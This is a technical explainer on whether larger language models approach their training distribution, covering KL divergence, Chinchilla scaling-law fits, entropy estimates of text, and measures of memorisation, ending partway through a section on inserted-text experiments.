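# Whether larger language models converge toward their training distribution, and how similar models trained on the same data become

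## Training data, the distribution behind it, and what closeness to it means

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow in a large body of text. The result is a base model. Most products add post-training, which tunes the model further on instructions, preferences or rewards for goals other than matching text.

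Training rewards a base model for matching the probabilities in its data, so we might expect larger models to come closer to the distribution behind that data, and therefore to one another. Models that fitted this distribution perfectly would indeed all be the same distribution, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. But no actual model fits perfectly, and for imperfect models the expectation combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The phrase "the distribution behind the data" also has more than one meaning.

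### Predicting the next token

After the words "The food was", a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland", in an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied this model using web text in which a token covers 4.79 characters on average.

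Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a next-token model also defines a distribution over complete texts. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q for the model's. Three quantities describe how well q predicts:

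Entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Each sum runs over all tokens x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base 2 the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is the average log-loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities: zero if only one token can follow, 0.693 nats for a fair coin. Cross-entropy is the average log-loss of a predictor that uses q while the tokens arrive according to p. Subtracting one from the other leaves the KL divergence, which gives the identity on which most of the subject rests:

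cross-entropy loss = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy of p, and only the true distribution attains it. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explain the same fact through data compression. A code designed for q uses more bits than necessary on text drawn from p, and the KL divergence is the expected number of extra bits.

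The entropy term comes from the choices open to a writer, and no model can remove it. The rest of the loss, called excess loss, is due to the model's own shortcomings. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates excess loss with a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.693 nats on the question, all of it excess. After "The food was", even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because the writer could continue in several ways.

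On ordinary text, the measured loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's excess loss, which is its KL divergence from the source of the text. Arora and Goyal stress that nobody can compute the excess from a corpus alone, because that would require knowing the entropy. If two models with the same tokenizer are scored on a sufficiently large sample of the same text, the one with the lower loss has the smaller KL divergence, because the entropy is the same for both. Researchers try to estimate how far either model's divergence is from zero by fitting scaling laws, which are empirical curves of loss against model and data size.

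The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ. The training objective uses the first, which penalises a model without limit for giving zero probability to something that occurs. *Formal Aspects* notes that it has no explicit penalty for probability placed on gibberish. Such probability increases the divergence only by leaving less for real text. A small KL divergence is therefore weaker evidence about the text a model generates than about its predictions on text that people wrote.

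Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, so it cannot be compared directly between models with different vocabularies. The usual remedy is to compare bits per byte, which is the loss per token converted to bits and multiplied by the number of tokens per byte of text.

### Sample, source and human text at large

"Training distribution" can mean three things. The first is the training sample, the finite set of texts the model was trained on. It becomes a distribution if each of its N texts is given probability 1/N, and minimising cross-entropy against that distribution is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data. The second is the source distribution, the probability distribution that the sample is treated as coming from. The third is human text at large, which is everything people write, in the proportions they write it.

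A model can match its training sample exactly and still differ from the source the sample was drawn from. Suppose a context occurs ten times in the sample, seven times before token A and three times before token B, while the true probability of A in the source is 0.6. This split is not unusual, since a true probability of 0.6 yields exactly seven As in ten about 21% of the time. A model that gives A probability 0.6 matches the source but is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022 nats from the sample. A model that gives A probability 0.7 matches the sample but is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats from the source.

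| Model's probability for A | KL divergence from the sample (nats) | KL divergence from the source (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.023 |

No row has a zero in both columns. The model with the true probability has a higher loss on the training data than the model that matches the training frequency, 0.632 nats against 0.611, but a lower loss on fresh text from the source, 0.673 against 0.696.

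More data narrows the gap between the two targets. If the context had occurred ten thousand times, the share of As would almost always be within about 1.5 percentage points of 0.6. But most long contexts occur only once. The sample then gives probability 1 to whichever token followed, and a model that copied this would be infinitely far from any source in which another token was possible. To predict new text well, a model has to pool evidence from similar contexts. How much large models memorise instead concerns their relation to the sample.

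The one theoretical guarantee here concerns the amount of training data, not the number of parameters. *Formal Aspects* states the standard theorem that the best-fitting model converges to the source distribution as the number of texts grows, provided that the texts are independent draws from that distribution, some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it, and further strong conditions hold. According to the notes, the second condition probably fails in practice, in which case the model can at best reach the nearest distribution its parameters can express. The first condition is also an idealisation, because cutting documents into chunks is enough to break independence.

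The distribution behind the training data depends heavily on the developer. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an English corpus built from 22 collections, including filtered web pages, biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code and Enron emails. Its builders chose how heavily to weight each collection. They included English Wikipedia three times in a full pass, which raised its share from 0.8% of the raw bytes to 1.5% of the weighted corpus, while the share of web pages fell from 28% to 18%.

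Newer corpora involve far more selection. The pipeline for the open Olmo 3 models began with 252.6 billion web documents (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers sorted these by topic and quality score, repeated the best text up to seven times and dropped the worst. To choose the share of each topic, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, then solved for the mixture with the best predicted average result on a suite of test tasks. Programming code rose from about 1.5% of the collected tokens to 6.9% of the final mix. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would match a mixture that its developers designed to produce a capable model and that exists only in their dataset.

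Nobody has set the proportions for human text as a whole, such as how many private letters should count for one court opinion, so it is doubtful that it forms a single distribution. A model can also do well on text from the same source as its training data and badly on other text. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models trained mostly on web pages and books, performed poorly on many of the Pile's components, including academic writing.

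The entropy of human text is just as hard to determine. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon estimated it by having people guess the next character of a passage, and took his results to mean that knowing more than about 100 preceding characters helps little. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models instead of people. The models' average loss, which is an upper bound on the entropy, was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context for web text. For poetry, the loss was markedly higher and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether such differences come from the genres themselves or from how much of each genre was in the training data.

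In practice, researchers measure a model's closeness to the source distribution on held-out text. The Pile has a validation set and a test set, each containing 0.1% of the data, chosen uniformly at random. A model's loss on these texts estimates its cross-entropy against the Pile's mixture, provided the training set contains no copies of them. Gao and colleagues could not rule out such copies.

### What "larger" can mean

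A claim about larger models depends on what else changes with size. One design adds parameters and keeps the data fixed. If every model is trained on 300 billion tokens, a model with 70 million parameters has over 4,000 training tokens per parameter, and one with 12 billion has 25. This design isolates the effect of size, but it also gives the larger model more capacity to fit the peculiarities of the same finite sample.

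Developers more often increase model size and the amount of training text together. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the 13-billion model on 5 trillion and the 32-billion model on 6 trillion. The 32-billion model went through its data one and a half times, so a difference between it and the 7-billion model may come from size, additional text or repetition.

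"Larger" can also mean wider. A network processes its input in successive layers, and its width is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token. Width and depth affect the loss surprisingly little once the parameter count is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Because most of the loss is entropy, a 3% difference in loss is a larger percentage of the excess over entropy. If entropy made up four fifths of the loss, it would be 15% of the excess. Even with similar losses, a 6-layer network can hardly go through the same sequence of steps as a 48-layer one.

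### Seeds, representations and the Pythia models

Two training runs with the same design and data still produce different models, because training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a model comes from its design and data, and how much from chance.

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of numbers it computes for that input at that layer. Representations from different models can't be compared number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and the tenth number in one model has no particular counterpart in another. Similarity measures instead compare, for example, which inputs have vectors close together in each model.

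Much of the evidence comes from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), because few other model families allow controlled comparisons. It includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. All eight received the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and 154 snapshots of each are public, from the untrained network to the finished model. A second set of eight trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times.

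The suite's models differ in depth, width and learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) as well as size. Some pairs come close to isolating the effect of width. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096, though their learning rates differ slightly. A more serious limit is that the original suite has only one run per size, so a difference between two sizes could be partly due to the random seed.

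van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled this gap for small models. They trained nine further runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which with the existing runs makes ten per size and fifty in all. The new seeds change both the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches. Because the training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, runs with different seeds draw on the same corpus but see it cut up differently. Two of the runs at 410 million parameters suffered sudden spikes in their loss, and later studies sometimes leave them out. Computing cost kept the team from going beyond 410 million, so the best public evidence on seeds concerns models far smaller than those in everyday use.

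### Four claims to keep apart

These terms let us split the original expectation into four claims about larger models: they come closer to the source distribution, they come closer to the training sample, their predictions become more similar to one another, and their representations become more similar to one another. None of these claims implies another by itself.

A model can be close to the sample without being close to the source, or the reverse. In the example above, the model that gives A probability 0.7 is close only to the sample, and the model that gives it 0.6 is close only to the source.

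Two models that are both close to the source can still differ from each other unless both match it exactly. If the source gives A a probability of 0.6 and two models give it 0.5 and 0.7, the KL divergences from the source to the models are 0.020 and 0.023 nats, but the divergence from the first model to the second is 0.087 nats because they err in opposite directions. Models close to the training sample can differ in the same way. Fehlauer and colleagues found that between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds moved apart while each model's loss kept falling.

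Models can also agree with each other without being close to either target. Two models that both give A probability 0.9 agree completely and are wrong by the same amount. Shortly before the divergence just described, the Pythia runs had become very similar because they were all predicting tokens by their overall frequency, and their predictions depended little on context.

The loss depends only on a model's output, so neither a good fit to the data nor agreement between models shows how they compute their outputs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) notes that many different parameter settings produce the same output distribution, for instance when a network's hidden units are reordered. A similarity measure can ignore reordering. But two networks might also reach the same probabilities through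 different intermediate steps, much as two programs can sort a list by different methods, and ruling that out requires an argument about architecture or training.

Models with similar representations can still fit the training distribution poorly or disagree in their predictions. Two copies of an untrained network have identical representations and predict badly, and two trained networks with identical representations could still differ in the last operation, which turns the final vector into scores for the tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues judged representations to be similar across seeds, but the same models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their evidence on representations came from small classifiers trained to predict properties such as parts of speech from the models' vectors, and two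 models can both do well on that test even if their vectors are arranged quite differently.

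## How the gap to the data distribution shrinks as models grow

Larger models trained on more text have lower loss on held-out text. The entropy of that text is the same for every model, so a lower loss means a model is closer to the distribution the text came from. It is harder to establish how close models can get, because that depends on where the loss would stop falling.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

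The best-known estimate comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measured losses. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

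Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the "entropy of natural text", the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the additional loss of the best network with N parameters, which cannot represent the source exactly. The term B/D^β is the further loss from training that network on a finite sample for a limited number of steps. If this interpretation is right, the last two terms sum to the excess loss, averaged over common and rare words. Both terms shrink slowly. Halving the parameter term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens, nearly all of which must be new to the model.

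Adding parameters while holding the training data fixed brings a model closer to the source but doesn't close the gap. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term falls from 0.35 nats at 1 billion parameters to 0.08 at 70 billion, while the data term stays at 0.16. The excess loss therefore falls from 0.52 to 0.25 nats, and two thirds of what remains comes from the limited data. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have a parameter term below 0.02 nats, but its data term would still be 0.16.

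Chinchilla illustrates how much the amount of training data matters. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation, but it had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 components of the Pile that DeepMind tested, for example 0.667 against 0.691 bits per byte on web pages, so the larger model was further from the distribution of these texts. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the two models also differed in their optimiser and slightly in their mix of training data.

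Under the Chinchilla law, adding parameters always helps a little. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a stricter law in which the excess loss depends only on whichever is scarcer, data or capacity, so enlarging a model that is short of data would bring almost no improvement. The Chinchilla law is a special case of this law, for models whose data and capacity are balanced. The derivation assumes that correlations within the training tasks follow power laws, so it gives a reason to take the data limit seriously but is not independent evidence for it.

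### Later fits

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fit the DeepMind results poorly. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a scatter plot. They read each model's size and computation from the position of its point, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. After excluding five outliers with very little data per parameter, they obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

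They identified two reasons for the difference. DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a separate fit, based on DeepMind's results for models trained on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. It sets α and β equal, at 0.353, and its floor is 1.87 nats. The table applies all three sets of constants to 1.4 trillion training tokens.

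| Fit | E | Parameter term at 1 billion | Parameter term at 70 billion | Data term | Loss at 70 billion | Excess at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (C4) | 1.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.02 | 0.16 |

The first two rows describe the same experiments, and their predicted losses for a 70-billion-parameter model are almost equal. But the excess, which is the estimated distance to the source, is more than a third smaller in the second row because more of the loss counts as entropy there.

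Even the smaller figure is a large divergence for whole texts, because the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.16 nats per token, the excess for a 1,000-token passage is about 160 nats, so the source would typically give the passage more than 10^65 times the probability that the model gives it.

An error in E can go unnoticed for a long time because the law's main practical use, deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens, does not depend on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the constant E disappears from that calculation when one solves for the minimum loss. A fit can therefore be good enough for planning a training run and still give a poor estimate of the entropy.

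### Does a loss near E mean a model near the source?

A model whose loss approaches E approaches the source only if E equals the source's entropy. Writing H for that entropy, we can split the true excess into two parts:

L − H = (L − E) + (E − H)

A scaling law gives an estimate of the first part, on the assumption that the second is zero. Arora and Goyal state this assumption in a footnote, where they say that the model learns the language distribution perfectly as it and its dataset grow together without limit. If the architecture or training method has a weakness that scale does not remove, losses will level off above the entropy, and larger models will converge on a distribution other than the source.

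The value of E also depends on the formula. The older law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as models and datasets grow. Adding a constant gives the loss a positive floor, whose height depends on how the formula describes the rest of the curve.

Suppose that 0.3 nats of the loss came from patterns that models learn so slowly that increasing the data a hundredfold, from 5 to 500 billion tokens, removed only a tenth of it, or 0.03 nats. A fit would probably count most of this loss as entropy, although it would be excess loss that more data could eventually remove. The standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E does not cover this possibility, because they calculated it assuming that the formula is correct.

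The Chinchilla law may be unreliable outside the range of the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law describes DeepMind's full set of results well, but that when the fit uses only the smaller runs, the predictions for larger runs get worse as the difference in computation grows.

*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with a formula in which the effects of parameters and data interact. On one collection of training runs, both fit almost perfectly, with R² values (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.995 and 0.998. But when the two were extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla law had about three times the error of the new formula. However, a variant of the Chinchilla law had the smallest error at the farthest points of the full collection.

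Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when quite different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a problem for scaling laws. The effect matters especially for E, the formula's value at infinite model size and infinite data, because that limit is as far outside the measurements as possible.

### Estimates of the entropy of text

The entropy is difficult to measure by other means too. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, a model's expected loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the entropy. A better model gives a tighter upper bound, but no model's loss gives a lower bound, because we can't tell from the loss how much a better predictor could reduce it. If the best available model has a loss of 2 nats per token, the entropy could be 1.9 or 1.2. The text must also be new to the model, because a memorised passage can have a loss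 far below the entropy.

Shannon's guessing experiments led to an estimate of about 1 bit per character for printed English. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) scored 925 Reddit stories with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and found an average loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. Both estimates could still be above the true entropy, because human guessers and language models can miss structure in a text.

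The same researchers also tried a calculation that does not use a model's loss. They imagine dividing a text at random into at most K pieces, then dividing each piece the same way until only single tokens remain. The entropy of this process depends only on K, and for K = 4 it is about 2.5 nats per token, very close to the measured loss. They had already proposed K = 4 in earlier work, speculating that human working memory sets the limit. That value best matched the sizes of the pieces when a language model divided real stories into coherent parts. The agreement between the entropy and the loss is intriguing, but nothing in the mathematics requires it, because the calculation counts ways of dividing a text, not ways of wording it. The calculation therefore does not supply the missing lower bound.

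The entropy also differs between kinds of text. Chinchilla's loss on the Pile was 0.34 bits per byte for code, 0.67 for web pages and 1.03 for chat logs. A corpus with more code would therefore have a lower floor, even if the models were no better at predicting any particular kind of text. Arora and Goyal point out that E also depends on how the tokenizer divides text into tokens. E is therefore at best the entropy of one mixture of text under one tokenizer, not a constant of human language.

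### How context length changes the floor

Even for a fixed mixture and tokenizer, the entropy depends on how much preceding text a predictor can use. More context cannot make an ideal predictor worse, so H_n, the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, never rises as n grows, and it approaches a limit H_∞.

A model with a context of at most T tokens cannot have an average loss below the average of H_n over contexts up to that length. If E estimates a property of text, it estimates this average. A model could achieve this minimum loss and still be some distance from the distribution of complete documents, because it could not capture any dependency longer than its context.

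Nobody knows how low H_∞ is. The losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured on web text showed no plateau and were below half a bit per character at the longest contexts. These results are compatible with Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 conjecture, which implies that H_∞ is zero, so the next character would become almost certain given enough preceding text. The results do not establish the conjecture, because the decline is slow and could still level off.

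*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers an explanation for the slow decline. It treats a text as the product of a grammar that the reader does not know in advance. A longer context narrows the possible grammars and so reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predicted curve agrees with the measurements at long context lengths, where the theory should apply best.

If H_n keeps falling with n, how quickly can a model learn to use the longer context? Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, answer this with a derivation that starts from two measurable properties of text. They assume that the entropy approaches its limit as a power of the context length:

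H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

They also assume that the statistical association between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β). This β describes the text and is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla law.

A model has to detect these associations in a finite sample. With P training tokens, the estimated frequencies of token pairs have random errors of about 1/√P. The association at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√P, which limits the usable context to

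n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose that the model makes good use of everything within this distance and no use of anything beyond it. Its loss is then roughly the entropy at n*, and substituting n* into the first formula gives the scaling law:

L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

More data helps, in this account, mainly because it lets the model use text from further back.

The team measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained small models from scratch on different amounts of each.

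| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The measured decline in loss agreed with the prediction, within its uncertainty, on WikiText and over most of the range on TinyStories, even though the formula had no constants fitted to the learning curves. However, the team could not calculate γ from the text alone, because counting every long context is impossible. They estimated it from the losses of trained models and checked that several architectures gave nearly the same value.

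If H_∞ is the floor, these exponents imply that the loss approaches it very slowly. Halving the distance would take about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and 137 times for WikiText, compared with 12 times for the data term of the original Chinchilla law. The corpora and models differ, but the choice of floor probably explains part of the contrast. Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the loss itself, which in effect sets H_∞ to zero over the range they tested. Over a limited range, a shallow decline toward zero can look much like a steeper decline toward a positive floor, but the two imply very different distances to the source.

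The experiments covered a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, so extrapolating the result to much longer contexts would be risky. If the WikiText power law continued with H_∞ at zero, every tenfold increase in context would reduce the entropy by about 46%. On web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that entropy falls much more slowly at long contexts than the trend at short contexts would suggest. The theory gives good reason to think that the floor depends on context length, but it does not establish how low the floor can go.

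Majumdar's theory treats the floor as the entropy of the output given everything the model can see, so supplying a relevant document can lower the floor without changing the model. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from information that exists but is missing from the input. Majumdar distinguishes this from choices, such as a creative writer's, that no further information would determine.

### Which part of the loss falls with size

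A lower loss could mean that a model is better at identifying the correct token, or that it assigns more accurate probabilities to the candidates. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two using the correct token's rank. For each token in a test text, it counts how many other tokens the model gave a higher probability than the correct one. This count, e, is 0 when the model's first choice was correct.

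Let p_e be the share of cases with count e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the correct tokens received in those cases. Adding up all the Q_e gives a number C, and q_e is Q_e divided by C. The loss is then exactly

loss = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e/q_e) − log C

The first part, error-entropy, is small when the correct tokens nearly always have the same rank, usually the top one. The second, self-alignment, compares how often the correct token has each rank with the probability the model tends to give it at that rank. The third, confidence, reflects the overall size of those probabilities and is subtracted.

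The team evaluated 32 public models, from the smallest Pythia model to models with about 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 documents each from Wikipedia, C4 and the GitHub code in the Pile. They then tested how well a simple power law in model size, with no constant term, fitted the loss and each of its parts. These are the R² values for all models together:

| Text | Loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
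|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only error-entropy falls as models grow. It made up about 80 to 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They use this to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts.

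The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. A positive entropy would produce the same slowdown, because a loss with a floor can't follow a power law with no constant term indefinitely. The models also come from families with different training data, so the pooled results mix the effect of size with the effect of data. Within the Qwen family alone, self-alignment also follows a power law well, with R² between 0.85 and 0.95. For the Pythia and GPT-2 families on C4, the total loss fits a power law slightly better than error-entropy does.

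A more basic difficulty in judging convergence on the source is that error-entropy does not measure distance from it. In a context where token A has a true probability of 0.6 and token B has 0.4, a model that gives these exact probabilities ranks the tokens in the same order as a model that gives 0.9 and 0.1, so both have an error-entropy of 0.673 nats. But the second model has 0.31 nats of excess loss, all of it in self-alignment, while the first has none.

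Across several contexts, the three parts do not separate entropy from excess loss. Suppose half of the contexts are like this one and the other half have only one possible token. A perfect predictor would have an error-entropy of 0.500, a self-alignment of 0.040 and a confidence of 0.203. Its loss would be 0.500 + 0.040 − 0.203 = 0.337 nats, which is exactly the entropy. The error-entropy alone is larger than that, even though the predictor makes no avoidable errors.

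Yan and colleagues also argue that if models' probabilities represented a single real distribution of language, different models would give the same probabilities. That would follow only for models that had already reached the distribution, since imperfect models err in different ways. The rank results are good evidence that larger models tend to rank the correct token higher, but this can happen even if the probabilities they assign to those tokens don't become more accurate.

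## Memorising the training sample

Training can lower a model's loss on the training sample in two ways. The model can learn patterns that hold in any text from the source, which also lowers its loss on held-out text. Or it can memorise the sample by storing details of particular texts, which does not lower its loss on held-out text. A model has memorised a training text to the extent that the text's presence in the sample leads the model to give it more probability than the source distribution warrants.

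In the earlier example of token A, the model that copied the sample's frequencies had a lower loss on the ten training cases than the true distribution had. Over all ten the difference is 0.22 nats, or about 0.3 bits. This is information about the sample that will not help with new text. For a whole text x, the corresponding quantity is

memorised bits = log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

where q(x) is the probability that the model gives the text and p(x) is its probability under the source. If the source gives a passage a probability of 2^−200 and the model gives it 2^−150, the model has memorised 50 bits. A passage that counts from 1 to 100 is different. Once the pattern is clear, both probabilities are high, so the ratio stays near 1 even if the model can recite the whole passage.

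Nobody knows p(x) for real text, so researchers have to use a substitute or do without it. Their choice affects how much predictable text they count as memorised.

### Measures of memorisation

The most common test is extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompt a model with a passage from its training data and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the output matches the real continuation exactly, that continuation counts as extractable. The test is simple and bears directly on privacy and copyright. But it makes no allowance for predictable text, so it would count the numbers from 1 to 100 as memorised. It also misses passages that training has made much more probable but that the model cannot yet reproduce.

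Comparing the loss on training text with the loss on held-out text accounts for how predictable the text is, if both samples are large and come from the same source. With small samples, the comparison can mislead. In the example above, even the true distribution has a lower loss on the ten training cases than on fresh text, because the training sample happened to contain more As than usual.

For a single text, the cleanest comparison is between models trained with it and models trained without it:

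counterfactual memorisation = E[log q_with(x)] − E[log q_without(x)]

Here E is an average over training runs. This method takes a lot of compute because each text needs its own retrained models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train 50 small models, each with a different passage left out, to score 50 passages this way in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*.

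Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation as information. They replace the source with a reference model r, such as a larger model trained on much more text, and count

max(0, log₂ [q(x) / r(x)])

This measure of memorisation is how many bits shorter a compressed copy of the text becomes when the compression program can use the trained model as well as the reference model. It can miss memorisation in a weak model, because the count is zero if the reference model still gives a passage a higher probability than the weak model does after training on it.

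### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues established the main trends in memorisation using GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They tested whether each model could produce the next 50 tokens of about 500,000 training sequences, chosen to include plenty of heavily repeated text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of sequences completed by 19 percentage points. The share also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a sequence occurred in the training data. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so extraction with short prompts gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

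These percentages are high because the sample favoured repeated text. When the team chose sequences at random and gave long prompts, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%.

To check that larger models were not simply better at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the repetition-heavy sample, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better. Most of its correct completions were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. GPT-2 predicts much of the Pile poorly, so some of the difference may come from GPT-Neo's better general fit to the Pile rather than from memorisation.

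Later studies find the same trend at larger scale. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) tested 20 models from six families, prompting each with 32 tokens and asking for the next 32. Within families, extraction rose with model size. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reproduced 39,219 of the sampled sequences. The 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 96,284, or 2.5 times as many, although it also trained on more text and went through part of it twice. Rates differed up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, but this is hard to compare with the others because code is much more predictable than prose.

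Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much extractable text is memorised in the strict sense by comparing a continuation's probability after its real prompt with its average probability after 5,000 random passages of training text. If a continuation such as "John Doe" is fairly likely after almost anything, a model can produce it without having stored the particular passage. In the largest models they tested, 55 to 90% of extractable sequences failed this test. The number that passed grew with model size, but generally more slowly than the number of extractable sequences, so an increasing share of what larger models could reproduce was common text.

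Predictable text can still pass the test as memorised. In the passage that counts to 100, "51, 52, 53" is very likely after "48, 49, 50" and unlikely after a random prompt, so it would pass even though the counting pattern alone explains the difference. The threshold for passing is also set separately for each model, so the trend with model size is less certain than the overall finding that extraction overstates memorisation.

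### Experiments with inserted text

Observational studies cannot easily separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text that tends to be repeated. In the training data of one set of models that Carlini and colleagues tested, many of the sequences that occurred about 140 times were mostly blank space, so the models reproduced sequences in this group more easily than sequences that occurred more often.

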